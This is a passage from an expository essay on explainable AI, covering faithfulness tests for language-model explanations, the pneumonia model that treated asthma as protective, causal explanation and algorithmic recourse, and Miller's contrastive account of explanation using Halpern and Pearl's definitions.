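The label does depend on the text here, because the second network sees nothing else, but it may depend more on the text's form than on its content. A network given only the workers' explanations could recover the label 97% of the time. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2023) points out that "A is a B" usually goes with entailment and "A is not a B" with contradiction. The first network could therefore pick up a label from a cue word and pass it on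 through its phrasing.

According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), researchers who use e-SNLI typically draw 50 to 100 of the human explanations at random and compare them by hand with the model's. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe agreement with human explanations as a measure of plausibility. The comparison would not show whether the model's explanations are faithful, because to measure that, researchers have to find out what influences the model.

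### Inserting a word

Nobody has a list of the words a network relied on, so an explanation can't be checked against one. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead add a word to the input and see whether the model's label changes. If it does, the added word made a difference, and a faithful explanation of the new label should mention it. They call this the counterfactual test.

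In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model labels the pair "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. When the researchers change "suit" to "blue suit", the model changes its label to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", fails the test because it doesn't mention the colour.

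Atanasova and colleagues trained four kinds of T5-based systems on e-SNLI and on two common-sense datasets, CoS-E and ComVE. They then inserted words into the test inputs, using either random adjectives and adverbs or words proposed by another network they had trained, and looked for insertions that changed the label without appearing in the explanation. They found such an insertion for 31% to 37% of all test inputs in e-SNLI, 49% to 59% in CoS-E and 43% to 52% in ComVE, depending on the system.

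These figures are not estimates of how many explanations are unfaithful. The researchers tried many insertions on each input and counted the input if any of them exposed a failure, so a longer search could find more. An explanation can also pass by mentioning the added word while leaving out everything else that mattered. The added word might affect the prediction indirectly, by making the model rely more on other words, although Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare.

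Other tests check whether the model behaves as its explanation implies it should. In another of Atanasova and colleagues' examples, a model labels a pair "neutral" with the explanation that people talking "does not mean they are having a chat". The researchers then give it "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis. The model labels this pair "entailment", which contradicts its explanation.

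Sia and colleagues rewrite the hypothesis to match the explanation. If a model rejects "There are people playing the piano" because the people are playing woodwind instruments, it should accept "There are people playing woodwind instruments".

All of these tests compare some of a model's outputs with others, so *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), by Parcalabescu and Frank, raises the question of whether they measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A failure is still informative, because an explanation that omits a word that changed the label is incomplete. But passing is weaker evidence, because two programs that work differently can give the same answers, as the table-keeping and backward-searching programs do in the story about Mary.

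### A flaw in the counterfactual test

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) noticed in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could get a perfect score on the counterfactual test by repeating its entire input as the explanation. That explanation would always mention the inserted word, but a useful explanation also has to leave out words that made no difference, so that readers can tell which ones mattered.

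The test also does not measure the size of an effect. A word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can change the model's answer and so count as decisive, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not count.

Siegel and colleagues' corrected version measures how far each insertion shifts the model's probabilities. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of label *x* before the insertion and *Q*(*x*) its probability afterwards, the size of the shift is

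½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

with the sum running over all the labels. This is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to labels that had none before. The score for a model is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A score of 0 means that a mention tells the reader nothing about the word's effect. Repeating the whole input no longer helps, because the explanation then mentions harmless words as often as important ones.

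The correction changes which explanations look best. The table shows results for Llama 2 70B, a Meta language model, when it answered before explaining. ECQA is a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions.

| Task | Label changed but explanation omitted the word | Correlation between effect and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

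The ECQA explanations do best on the original test, with the fewest omissions, but worst on the corrected one. They tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

Some researchers still use the original version. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compares methods of producing explanations by how often the explanations leave out the inserted word. A method that made explanations longer could appear more faithful on that measure.

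### The 2025 results

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of the same three tasks. In one example, the premise is that an older man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gives "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. It explains that sweeping suggests he might be outdoors, but that he could also be inside a building.

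The researchers then change "building" to "greyish building". The probability of "entailment" rises from 0.2% to 93.8%, a shift of 0.94 on the scale above. The model's new explanation is that the man is sweeping the ground, which implies he is outdoors.

The man was sweeping in both versions, and the first time that was not enough for the model to answer "entailment". Sweeping therefore cannot explain why the model answered "entailment" rather than "neutral" after the change, though someone who read only the second explanation would probably find it sensible. In 2021, Wiegreffe and Marasović knew of no collection of human-written explanations that answered why an input has one label instead of another.

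The 2025 study also found a problem with the correlation measure. Random insertions rarely change a model's answer, and on ComVE only 1.4% changed the answer of the same Qwen model. Because unimportant words are so common, mentioning one lowers the correlation more than missing an important word does, so the measure favours short explanations.

Siegel and colleagues therefore asked models for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each length, they recorded how often the explanations mentioned words that had changed the answer and how often they mentioned words that had not. They combined these rates into a score that runs from 0.5, if mentions give no information about which words changed the answer, to 1, if they separate the two kinds of word perfectly.

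Within each family, larger models scored higher, and models that were better at the tasks also gave more faithful explanations on every measure. This is evidence that a model's written explanations have some connection to how it reaches its answers. However, the tests cover only inserted adjectives and adverbs, and an explanation gets credit for containing the inserted word even if it misdescribes the word's role.

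The choice of tasks may matter more. An accurate model probably answers common-sense questions using much the same considerations that people would cite, so if it has learned to give people's reasons, its explanations will often be faithful. Siegel and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to cases where a model relies on something people would disapprove of, such as a demographic bias. In those cases, the plausible explanation would differ from the faithful one.

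### Models that state a rule before answering

Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained models to write an if-then rule before each answer. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. In one test story, Noah leaves the patio while a sweater is in a bucket, and Hannah then moves it to the pantry. The question is where Noah will look for the sweater, and the answer is the bucket, because he didn't see Hannah move it.

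In the reinforcement learning used for training, a model tries out responses and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response gains 2 points for a correct answer and loses 2 for a wrong one. It also gains 0.5 points if it has the required format, which includes a rule containing "if" followed by some text, and loses 0.5 otherwise. The content of the rule doesn't affect the score.

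Models trained this way averaged 74.2% accuracy across four sets of stories and five sizes of Qwen model. Models trained by the same method to reason freely before answering averaged 67.0%. When Oh and colleagues instead trained models to imitate rules and answers written in advance, accuracy was only 61.4%, compared with 66.7% for models that imitated the answers alone. A model can therefore learn to write rules of the right kind and still do worse at the task than one trained only on the answers.

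The model writes the rule before the answer, so the rule could influence the answer, unlike text added afterwards. Two experiments bear on whether it does. In the first, Oh and colleagues checked whether the rules helped only because they were short by telling the freely reasoning models to keep to about one sentence. On the hardest set of stories, this raised the largest model's accuracy from 56.7% to 61.1%, while the version that wrote rules reached 65.6%. Brevity may therefore account for about half of the advantage in that model, but it accounted for much less in the next largest.

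In the second experiment, they gave the rules to another model, GPT-4o-mini, along with the stories. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters mostly improved its accuracy, and rules from smaller models reduced it. The larger models' rules evidently contain useful information, but this doesn't show that the larger models used that information in their own answers.

What some of the rules mean cannot be the reason for the model's answer. For the sweater story, the smallest model wrote "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket", and then answered correctly. In another story, Tanya inspects computer code that looks free of errors, and a colleague brings in donuts. The same model wrote that if Tanya notices the donuts, she believes the code is free of errors, and it again answered correctly. Mentioning the bucket in a rule might still make "bucket" a more likely answer, but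 the rule would then be working as a hint.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't check whether a rule is correct or whether the model uses it. They suggest that the gains may come from short intermediate text or from the fixed format. A direct test would be to stop the model after it writes a sensible rule, replace the rule with one that points to the pantry, and let the model continue. If it still answered "bucket", the original rule was probably not needed. They don't report such a test, but researchers have used similar interventions on the longer step-by-step reasoning of large language models.

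### What the written explanations are good for

A defender of these collections could reply that most people who want an explanation don't care how a network works internally, and that a good justification is often what a learner needs. A child who asks why the dog can't be in his yard learns something from the sentence about race tracks, whether a model used that fact or has never seen it.

Training on the written explanations can also improve models. Camburu and colleagues used the explanations to train a network that reads sentences, then tested it on ten other language tasks. On four of them it did significantly better than a version trained without explanations, and on one it did worse. A control version, which learned to reproduce the original sentences instead, did worse on six and better on two. The benefit seems to come from the explanations and not just from extra training to generate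 text. It was small, though, with most scores changing by less than one percentage point.

GLUCOSE has a more direct use in Braid, whose proofs can include rules generated by a network trained on GLUCOSE. Those rules do help explain Braid's outputs, because Braid derives its answers from them.

Written explanations also help people check answers. A reader who knows what race tracks and yards are can judge whether the reason supports "contradiction" and accept or reject the label. This may be enough for a single answer, but the reader still can't tell how the model will behave next time. Someone checking the answer about the man sweeping could decide whether sweeping implies being outdoors without suspecting that the answer had changed because the building was greyish.

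Checking also depends on people knowing what a good reason looks like. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that even after intensive training, people may struggle to explain tasks such as detecting lies or predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. A model could learn to reproduce people's explanations for those tasks closely, but its text might still be a poor guide to both the right answer and how the model reached it.

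## The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

The rule about going somewhere is true of the world but may not describe the program that answered the question. A model that predicts deaths from pneumonia is the opposite case, because a statement that describes the model exactly would mislead a doctor about patients.

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for people at low risk, safer. One method learned if-then rules from patient records, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

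Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule reflected a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, though Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many. The treatment worked so well that these patients' risk of dying fell below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

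The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. The rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too. The researchers knew several ways to correct that one problem, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, but with a weight they could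 see and change.

### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of model. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and has 46 features for each patient, including age, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

The model is a generalized additive model with some pairs of features added:

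*g*(*E*[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, and *β*₀ is a baseline, the same for every patient. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that converts one feature, such as age, into a risk score. Each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for two features together, and people can read it as a heat map. The function *g* converts a probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while the sum of the baseline and scores can fall outside that range.

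Training first fits the best single-feature curves, then adds pairs of features that account for the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model has 56 terms, including the 46 single-feature curves.

A 10% risk of death corresponds to a baseline of about −2.2. The age curve gives patients under 50 a score of about −0.25, which lowers the risk to 8% if every other term is zero. At age 86 the score is about +0.35, which raises the risk to almost 14%.

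These attributions are exact because the model produces its output by adding them up. Removing a term changes the total by that term's score. A post-hoc method such as LIME only approximates the model, and methods based on Shapley values calculate contributions for models without separate terms.

The scores are exact for the log odds, so the effect of one extra point on the risk depends on the starting risk. It raises a risk from 4.7% to 11.9%, or from 50% to 73%. Each score is relative to the average training patient. A score for a pair of features belongs to both, so dividing it between them would require a further choice.

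This readability did not reduce accuracy on these patients. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846).

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

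Another term concerns blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function. Most patients have a zero in their records, usually because nobody measured it. The model gives those patients a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The score is exactly what the model uses to calculate risk, but it doesn't show that skipping the test protects patients.

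People need medical knowledge to see which terms are dangerous. Cancer raises the predicted risk and asthma lowers it, and the two graphs look equally credible. Once a doctor has spotted the problem, an engineer can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But the data can't show how far to raise it, because hospitals sent so few asthma patients home. Removing asthma and retraining may not solve the problem either. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature changes the terms for features correlated with it, so a term such as wheezing could absorb part of asthma's effect.

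### Sending an asthma patient home

In an invented example, 1,000 patients with asthma and pneumonia all go to intensive care and 50 die, but 250 of them would have died at home. A model trained on their records would predict a 5% risk of death. That is correct for patients who will receive intensive care, but the risk for those sent home is 25%. None of the model's 46 features records intensive care, so it cannot separate the effect of intensive care from the effect of asthma.

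In causal notation, the first quantity is *P*(death | asthma) and the second is *P*(death | asthma, *do*(send home)). The *do* means that someone sets the treatment instead of observing what doctors chose. The pneumonia model estimates only the first quantity. Data from more patients treated the same way would make that estimate more precise but would not give the second.

In one sense, asthma did protect these patients, because it led doctors to put them in intensive care. A similar patient without asthma might have received less treatment and died. But this protection depends on the doctors' response, which the project proposed to change.

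Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that an explanation meant to guide action should state which variables people must leave alone for the explanation to hold. In one of his examples, a short circuit starts a fire in an office building, the fire sets off the sprinklers, and the building survives. If the sprinklers work, the fire guarantees that the building won't burn down. Beckers' definition still doesn't count the fire as a cause of the building's survival, because the building would also have been guaranteed to survive if there had been no fire, without relying on the sprinklers.

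Intensive care protects asthma patients the way sprinklers protect a building. Telling a hospital that asthma patients are at low risk, provided they continue to go straight to intensive care, would be much safer than giving it the rule alone.

### Explaining the model or the world

Beckers distinguishes model explanations, which help people understand or audit a model, from action-guiding explanations, which also need a causal model of whatever the first model makes predictions about. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* calls these M-type and W-type, for model and world. In its example, a model correctly gives someone a 15% chance of a stroke within five years, with a LIME score of +0.2 for exercise habits. The person still can't infer from that score how exercising differently would affect the risk, because exercise may also change their weight, and training didn't test what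 happens when people change their habits.

Beckers regards feature attribution as purely associational. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* regards it as causal and holds that the important question is whether the model's structure matches the world's. The asthma score supports this second view. Changing "no asthma" to "asthma" on the form causes the model to output a lower risk, and the mistake is to assume that the same causal relation holds in patients.

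Afroogh and colleagues combine the two distinctions in a matrix with four boxes:

| | **Explanations of the model** | **Explanations of the world** |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal relationships** | Correctly identifying causes inside the model | Identifying causes inside the model, but wrongly implying that they are causes in the world |
| **Correlations** | Wrongly presenting correlations inside the model as causes | Presenting correlations from the model as explanations of the world |

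The asthma score belongs in the top left box, and the claim that asthma protects people from pneumonia belongs in the top right. Three of the boxes describe errors, and none describes a correct explanation of the world. This fits Afroogh and colleagues' view that explainable AI doesn't produce such explanations, although companies market it to doctors and other experts as if it did. These researchers would rather have experts verify a system's outputs.

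One of Afroogh and colleagues' own examples mixes up the columns. In a study of a language model that assigned brain-scan protocols, heat maps highlighted words whose removal made the model perform much worse. Experts found that the maps often missed the medically decisive concepts and highlighted generic words instead. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the maps misrepresented the model's reasoning. But the model may have relied on those generic words, in which case an accurate map would highlight them. The experts showed that the words were poor medical reasons, which is a fact about the world, not about the model.

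The matrix also leaves out correct statements about correlations in the world, such as "Asthma patients in these hospitals died less often." That observation could have prompted someone to find out why. Freiesleben's doctoral thesis includes work on designing explanation methods to infer such associations.

### Does every explanation need a causal model?

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". On this view, researchers can't agree on what makes an explanation correct because they have neglected the true causal model of the system, which is the standard that would settle the question. Such a model consists of equations for how each variable depends on others, plus the probabilities of outside factors the equations don't explain.

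Karimi sorts the field's work into six questions. Two are about the data, two are about how a model works, and two are about why it made a particular decision and what would have changed it. Karimi's two theorems are that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six, and that it is necessary because using any other causal model leads to a wrong answer to at least one.

The theorems depend heavily on their definitions. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model exactly, so having that model is unsurprisingly enough. The second theorem assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is almost the conclusion. Karimi replies that the theorems describe an ideal against which to measure real methods, much as statisticians use the best possible classifier as a standard although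 they rarely have it.

The second theorem also doesn't show that every question requires a causal model of the world. One of the six questions is how the model transforms inputs into outputs. For the pneumonia model, the formula and its 56 terms are a complete answer. A reader could use them to calculate any patient's score without knowing anything about intensive care.

In the proof for this question, Karimi argues that hidden variables may distort the relationship between inputs and outputs. That is true if the output is death, because intensive care affects who dies. If the output is the model's risk score, nothing is hidden, since anyone can change an input and recalculate the score. The proof starts with the model's function but then describes effects in the world.

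Elsewhere, Karimi says that questions about how a model works call for a causal model of that model. This version of the position is much easier to accept and fits well with *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. People need a causal account of whichever system they are asking about, and the additive formula is a causal account of the pneumonia model. The stronger claim, that the target is always "reality itself", conflicts with the asthma case, where the explanation of the model is exact and required no medical knowledge.

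Karimi concedes that explanations based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns, biases and anomalies. The asthma graph revealed such a pattern, but people recognised the pattern as dangerous because they knew how asthma affects the lungs and how hospitals treat it. They therefore relied on causal knowledge, though not in the form of equations.

Karimi also co-wrote Afroogh's paper, which is more cautious about causal methods. It argues that these methods don't repair explainable AI, because every causal claim needs assumptions that are hard to satisfy for large neural networks. *Position* acknowledges the same difficulties but urges researchers to work on approximate causal models anyway.

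### When the model makes the decision

The pneumonia model affects patients only if someone acts on its predictions. A bank's model may determine who gets a loan, so its output can directly cause real events. The applicant with 571 points would have scored 612 if she had lived at her address for eight years. That explains both her score and the refusal of her loan, but it doesn't explain why she would or wouldn't repay.

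*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* gives a deliberately silly example in which a bank tells an applicant that he would have got the loan if he had earned £5,000 more and owned two pets. If the model uses the number of pets, buying some could help him get the loan without making him more likely to repay it.

A hospital could put the pneumonia model in the same position by admitting patients according to their scores. The term that made asthma look protective would then become a cause of deaths, because recording a patient's asthma would lower the score, and a lower score could send the patient home, where they would be more likely to die.

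Even an applicant who only wants the money needs to know more than the bank's formula. In an example from Beckers, the bank grants a loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000.

An applicant earns 75,000 and has savings of 25,000, which gives 200,000. If her savings stayed the same, she would need an income of just over 100,000. But in this example people save 30% of their income on top of an initial deposit, which for her was 2,500. A higher income would also increase her savings, so just over 85,000 would be enough.

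The second figure is right only if she lets her savings grow. At an income of 86,000, she would have 28,300 in savings and a total of 227,500. If she spent 1,000 of that savings, the total would fall to 222,500 and the bank would refuse her. Beckers would therefore include in the explanation that her savings must continue to depend on her income.

In the same example, everyone with savings above a million has a safety deposit box at the bank. A model trained on past decisions could learn that people with a box always get a loan. As long as the bank uses its formula, renting a box won't help. But if the bank replaced the formula with the trained model, an applicant who rented a box would get a loan without being any richer or more likely to repay, because the box would now be an input to the decision.

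An auditor would want to know that the model relies on the box, but the bank shouldn't advise people to rent one. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish auditing a model from recourse, which is advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. They propose recommending only actions that improve both the model's prediction and the outcome it predicts.

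Karimi and other researchers had earlier developed a method of causal recourse. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup object that such recommendations can get people accepted without improving their real situation, which amounts to advising them to fool the model. They propose using causal knowledge to design decision systems that still predict accurately after people follow the advice. Someone who had become more likely to repay would then also be more likely to get the loan.

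Bad advice can eventually stop working even for people who only want to be accepted. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. If many people do this, the accounts no longer indicate who will repay. The lender's predictions get worse, so it retrains the model, and the old advice may no longer help anyone.

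They describe an action as a list of changes *a* and keep its two effects separate:

change in the person's features = *G*ₓᵀ*a*

change in the real outcome, such as ability to repay = *G*ᵧᵀ*a*

The matrix *G*ₓ includes knock-on effects, such as a higher income increasing savings. The dummy accounts change the features, and therefore the score, but not the real outcome.

Avasarala and colleagues repeatedly simulate people following the advice and the lender retraining on the results, until retraining no longer changes the model. They prove that the process reaches this point if people don't respond too strongly to the advice. In experiments with real and partly simulated credit data, accounting for causal effects produced models that gave people less reason to change features that don't affect repayment. The lender has to supply the causal links between the features and repayment, so a lender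 that wrongly believed credit card accounts made people better at repaying could end up rewarding those accounts again.

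## Miller's spider classifier: why a list of causes is not yet an explanation

The 56 terms of the pneumonia model account for every score exactly. But a doctor who wants to know why one patient scored higher than another still has to go through the terms and find the ones that matter. In a section of his survey headed "Causal Attribution is Not Causal Explanation", Miller argues that extracting a chain of causes and showing it to someone is only causal attribution. The person may be able to use the chain to work out an explanation, but they have to do that themselves. Miller doubts that ordinary users of most AI models could do so, even if the chain is displayed clearly.

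Miller describes explaining as a process with three steps: identifying the causes of an event, selecting a few of them, and conveying those to another person so that the other person understands. Attribution is only the first. Miller quotes the philosopher N. R. Hanson on a death in a road accident. A doctor might give the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a faulty brake, and a town planner as tall shrubs at the corner. All four can be right, and which one explains the death depends on who is asking and why.

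Miller also thinks that attribution is often the easiest part of the problem in AI, because the causes are well understood and accessible in the program. That was true of MYCIN, which kept a record of every rule it tried. It is much less true of large neural networks. Researchers who insert a word into a language model's input can see that the word changed the answer, but not how. Attribution is only the first of Miller's three steps, and nobody has mastered it for these models.

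### Four findings about people

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four main findings from them. He describes most of the experiments without giving figures.

Miller considers the most important finding to be that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why P happened rather than some foil Q. Chin-Parker and Cantelon tested this by asking some participants to describe robots from different categories and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. Those describing the robots mentioned significantly more features overall, while those explaining concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories.

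People also select explanations, citing one or two causes out of very many. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. In one version Mr Jones has taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in another he has taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined they were members of his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They were more likely to undo the route if they had read that it was unusual, and the departure time if they had read that he left early. When participants instead imagined they were members of the teenager's family, they more often undid something the teenager had done. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew a diagram of this short story that contains more than 20 events and 30 causes.

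The third finding is that explanations are social, in that people fit them to what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a fight at school. The report covered both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then had to tell a partner, secretly one of the researchers, why George had done it. Some believed their partner already knew about George, some that the partner knew about the circumstances, and some that the partner knew about neither. Participants tended to cite whatever they thought their partner didn't know.

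Finally, people care more about causes than about probabilities. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam. She won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%, because that doesn't explain what caused her mark. People also don't always prefer the likeliest explanation. Lombrozo described to participants a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. Without being told how common the diseases were, participants chose the single disease. When Lombrozo supplied figures that made the separate diseases likelier, many still chose the single one, and people preferred the separate diseases only when they were much likelier. The preference for a single disease weakened further when she gave participants the combined probability directly.

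The robot study shows that people look for differences when they explain categories, but not that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers whom Miller cites, think some don't. In their view, people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, to learn how a fact fits into the world, and a good answer then gives the whole chain of causes. Lombrozo found that people prefer simpler explanations, but a doctor who shared that preference would sometimes make the wrong diagnosis. I don't think her result gives designers a reason to build programs that favour a simpler explanation known to be less likely.

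Another experiment in the survey gives a better reason not to show people everything. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student called David studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions, expecting higher grades if he studied 3 hours and lower grades if he studied 31. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been picked at random. People normally assume that what someone tells them is relevant, so minor causes on a list can weaken the effect of the important one.

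### The arthropod table

Miller's running example is an imaginary program that labels images of arthropods, the group of animals that includes insects and spiders. It uses five features:

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

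If an image doesn't match any row, the program outputs "Unknown".

Suppose the classifier labels an image "Spider" and someone asks why. If they have no particular foil, a complete answer has to cite all five features. Citing the eight legs alone is not enough, because an animal with eight legs and two wings matches no row in the table. But if they ask why the label is "Spider" instead of "Beetle", Miller's imaginary program answers that the animal has eight legs, like a spider, whereas beetles have six.

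The person then asks how the program determined that there are eight legs, and it highlights the ones it counted. Asked why it associates eight legs with spiders, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. Asked why it didn't choose "Octopus", it replies that its function is to classify only arthropods. A display of the five features that produced the label would not include this information about the leg counter, the training and the program's purpose.

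The full list of features and the short answer about legs both describe the program. Miller (2018) notes in *Contrastive Explanation* that a real spider is a spider because of its genes, not its legs, but in the program the features do cause the label. Miller's distinction between attribution and explanation is therefore between two ways of treating the causes of a decision, not between the model and the world.

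### What counts as a cause

To make this precise, Miller starts from definitions by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008). Their *Causes and Explanations* defines a cause first and then an explanation.

The common test for whether something caused an event is whether the event would have happened without it. This test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose two arsonists, Ann and Bob, each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. The forest would still have burned without Ann's match, and the same is true of Bob's, so by this test neither match caused the fire.

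Halpern and Pearl describe a situation by a model *M*, which is a set of equations for how variables depend on one another, and a context *u*, which fixes the background circumstances. The suspected cause is that a variable *X* has the value *x*, and the event is *φ*. The symbol ⊨ means "makes it true that", ¬ means "not", and an arrow inside square brackets means that someone intervenes to set a variable. *X* = *x* is an actual cause of *φ* if it meets three conditions:

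1. Both really happened: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x* and *φ*.
2. Changing *X* can prevent the event, if necessary after setting some other variables *W* to chosen values: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*. To make sure that *X* is responsible and not the change to *W*, the event must still happen when *X* keeps its actual value and *W* is changed.
3. *X* contains nothing unnecessary. Ann's dropping a match and sneezing is not an actual cause, because the sneeze adds nothing.

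For the fire, let *W* be Bob's match and set it to "not dropped". The forest now burns if Ann drops her match and survives if she doesn't, so her match is a cause. By the same reasoning, Bob's match is also a cause.

The spider needs no such help from *W*. Changing the number of legs to six, and nothing else, changes the output:

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [legs ← 6] (label = Unknown)

The other four features pass the test in the same way. Even the missing stinger is a cause, since adding one would also give "Unknown". The definition therefore produces a list of five causes and gives no reason to mention one before another.

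### What the questioner already knows

Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as a fact the questioner doesn't know for certain but which, if true, would be a cause of the event whatever else she is unsure about. They represent her knowledge by *K*, the set of situations she considers possible. *X* = *x* is an explanation of *φ* for her if:

1. *φ* happens in every situation in *K*, so she accepts that there is something to explain.
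2. In every situation in *K* where *X* = *x* is true, it is enough to meet the first two conditions for a cause.
3. *X* contains nothing unnecessary.
4. *X* = *x* is true in some situations in *K* and false in others, so it would be news to her.

Now suppose the forest burns only if both arsonists, Ann and Bob, drop their matches. Each match is still a cause. If the questioner thinks lightning might have started the fire, the explanation has to name both arsonists, because naming only Ann would leave the questioner looking for an accomplice. But if the questioner already knows that only Ann and Bob could have started the fire, she can infer that both dropped their matches, so she needs no explanation.

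The same result holds for the spider program. An entomologist who knows the table and sees the label "Spider" can work out all five features, because only one row has that label. The fourth condition fails, so for her no fact about the features is an explanation. A beginner who has never seen the table needs to learn the rule itself. Halpern and Pearl extend their definition to people who are unsure about the model, and Miller uses the extended version to give such a beginner the spider's row of the table along with the features. The program and the causes of its output are the same for both people. This is the best formal support for Miller's claim that a list of causes can't be an explanation by itself, because whether it explains anything depends on *K*. It also shows that the definition is hard to apply, since a program rarely has information about what its user knows.

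The same approach helps separate causes from probabilities. Suppose Victoria has a tan, and someone learns that she went on holiday to the Canary Islands. The holiday doesn't fully explain the tan, because it might have been cloudy there and she might have used a tanning salon. If the chance that it was sunny is 0.9, Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. They also define a fact's explanatory power as the probability, judged before anyone observed the event, that the event would happen and the fact would explain it, given that the fact is true. A falling barometer makes rain much more probable but has an explanatory power of zero, because forcing the needle up wouldn't stop the rain. Halpern and Pearl admit that they have no rule for choosing between a probable explanation and one with more explanatory power.

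### Adding the foil

Neither of these definitions includes a foil, so Miller adds one. His contrastive cause is a pair: the value a variable actually has, and the value it would have in a case where the foil came true. For the question "why P rather than Q?", the pair ⟨*X* = *x*, *X* = *y*⟩ has to meet five conditions:

1. *X* = *x* is at least part of a cause of P.
2. Q did not happen.
3. In some situation that the model allows, *X* = *y* would be at least part of a cause of Q.
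4. The two halves of the pair have nothing in common.
5. The pair includes every difference that meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition does most of the work. Spiders and beetles both lack a stinger, so the stinger drops out. How much else drops out depends on the foil:

| Question | What differs |
|---|---|
| Why "Spider" rather than "Beetle"? | 8 legs, not 6; 8 eyes, not 2; no compound eyes; no wings |
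| Why "Bee" rather than "Fly"? | A stinger; 4 wings, not 2 |
| Why "Fly" rather than "Beetle"? | 5 eyes, not 2 |

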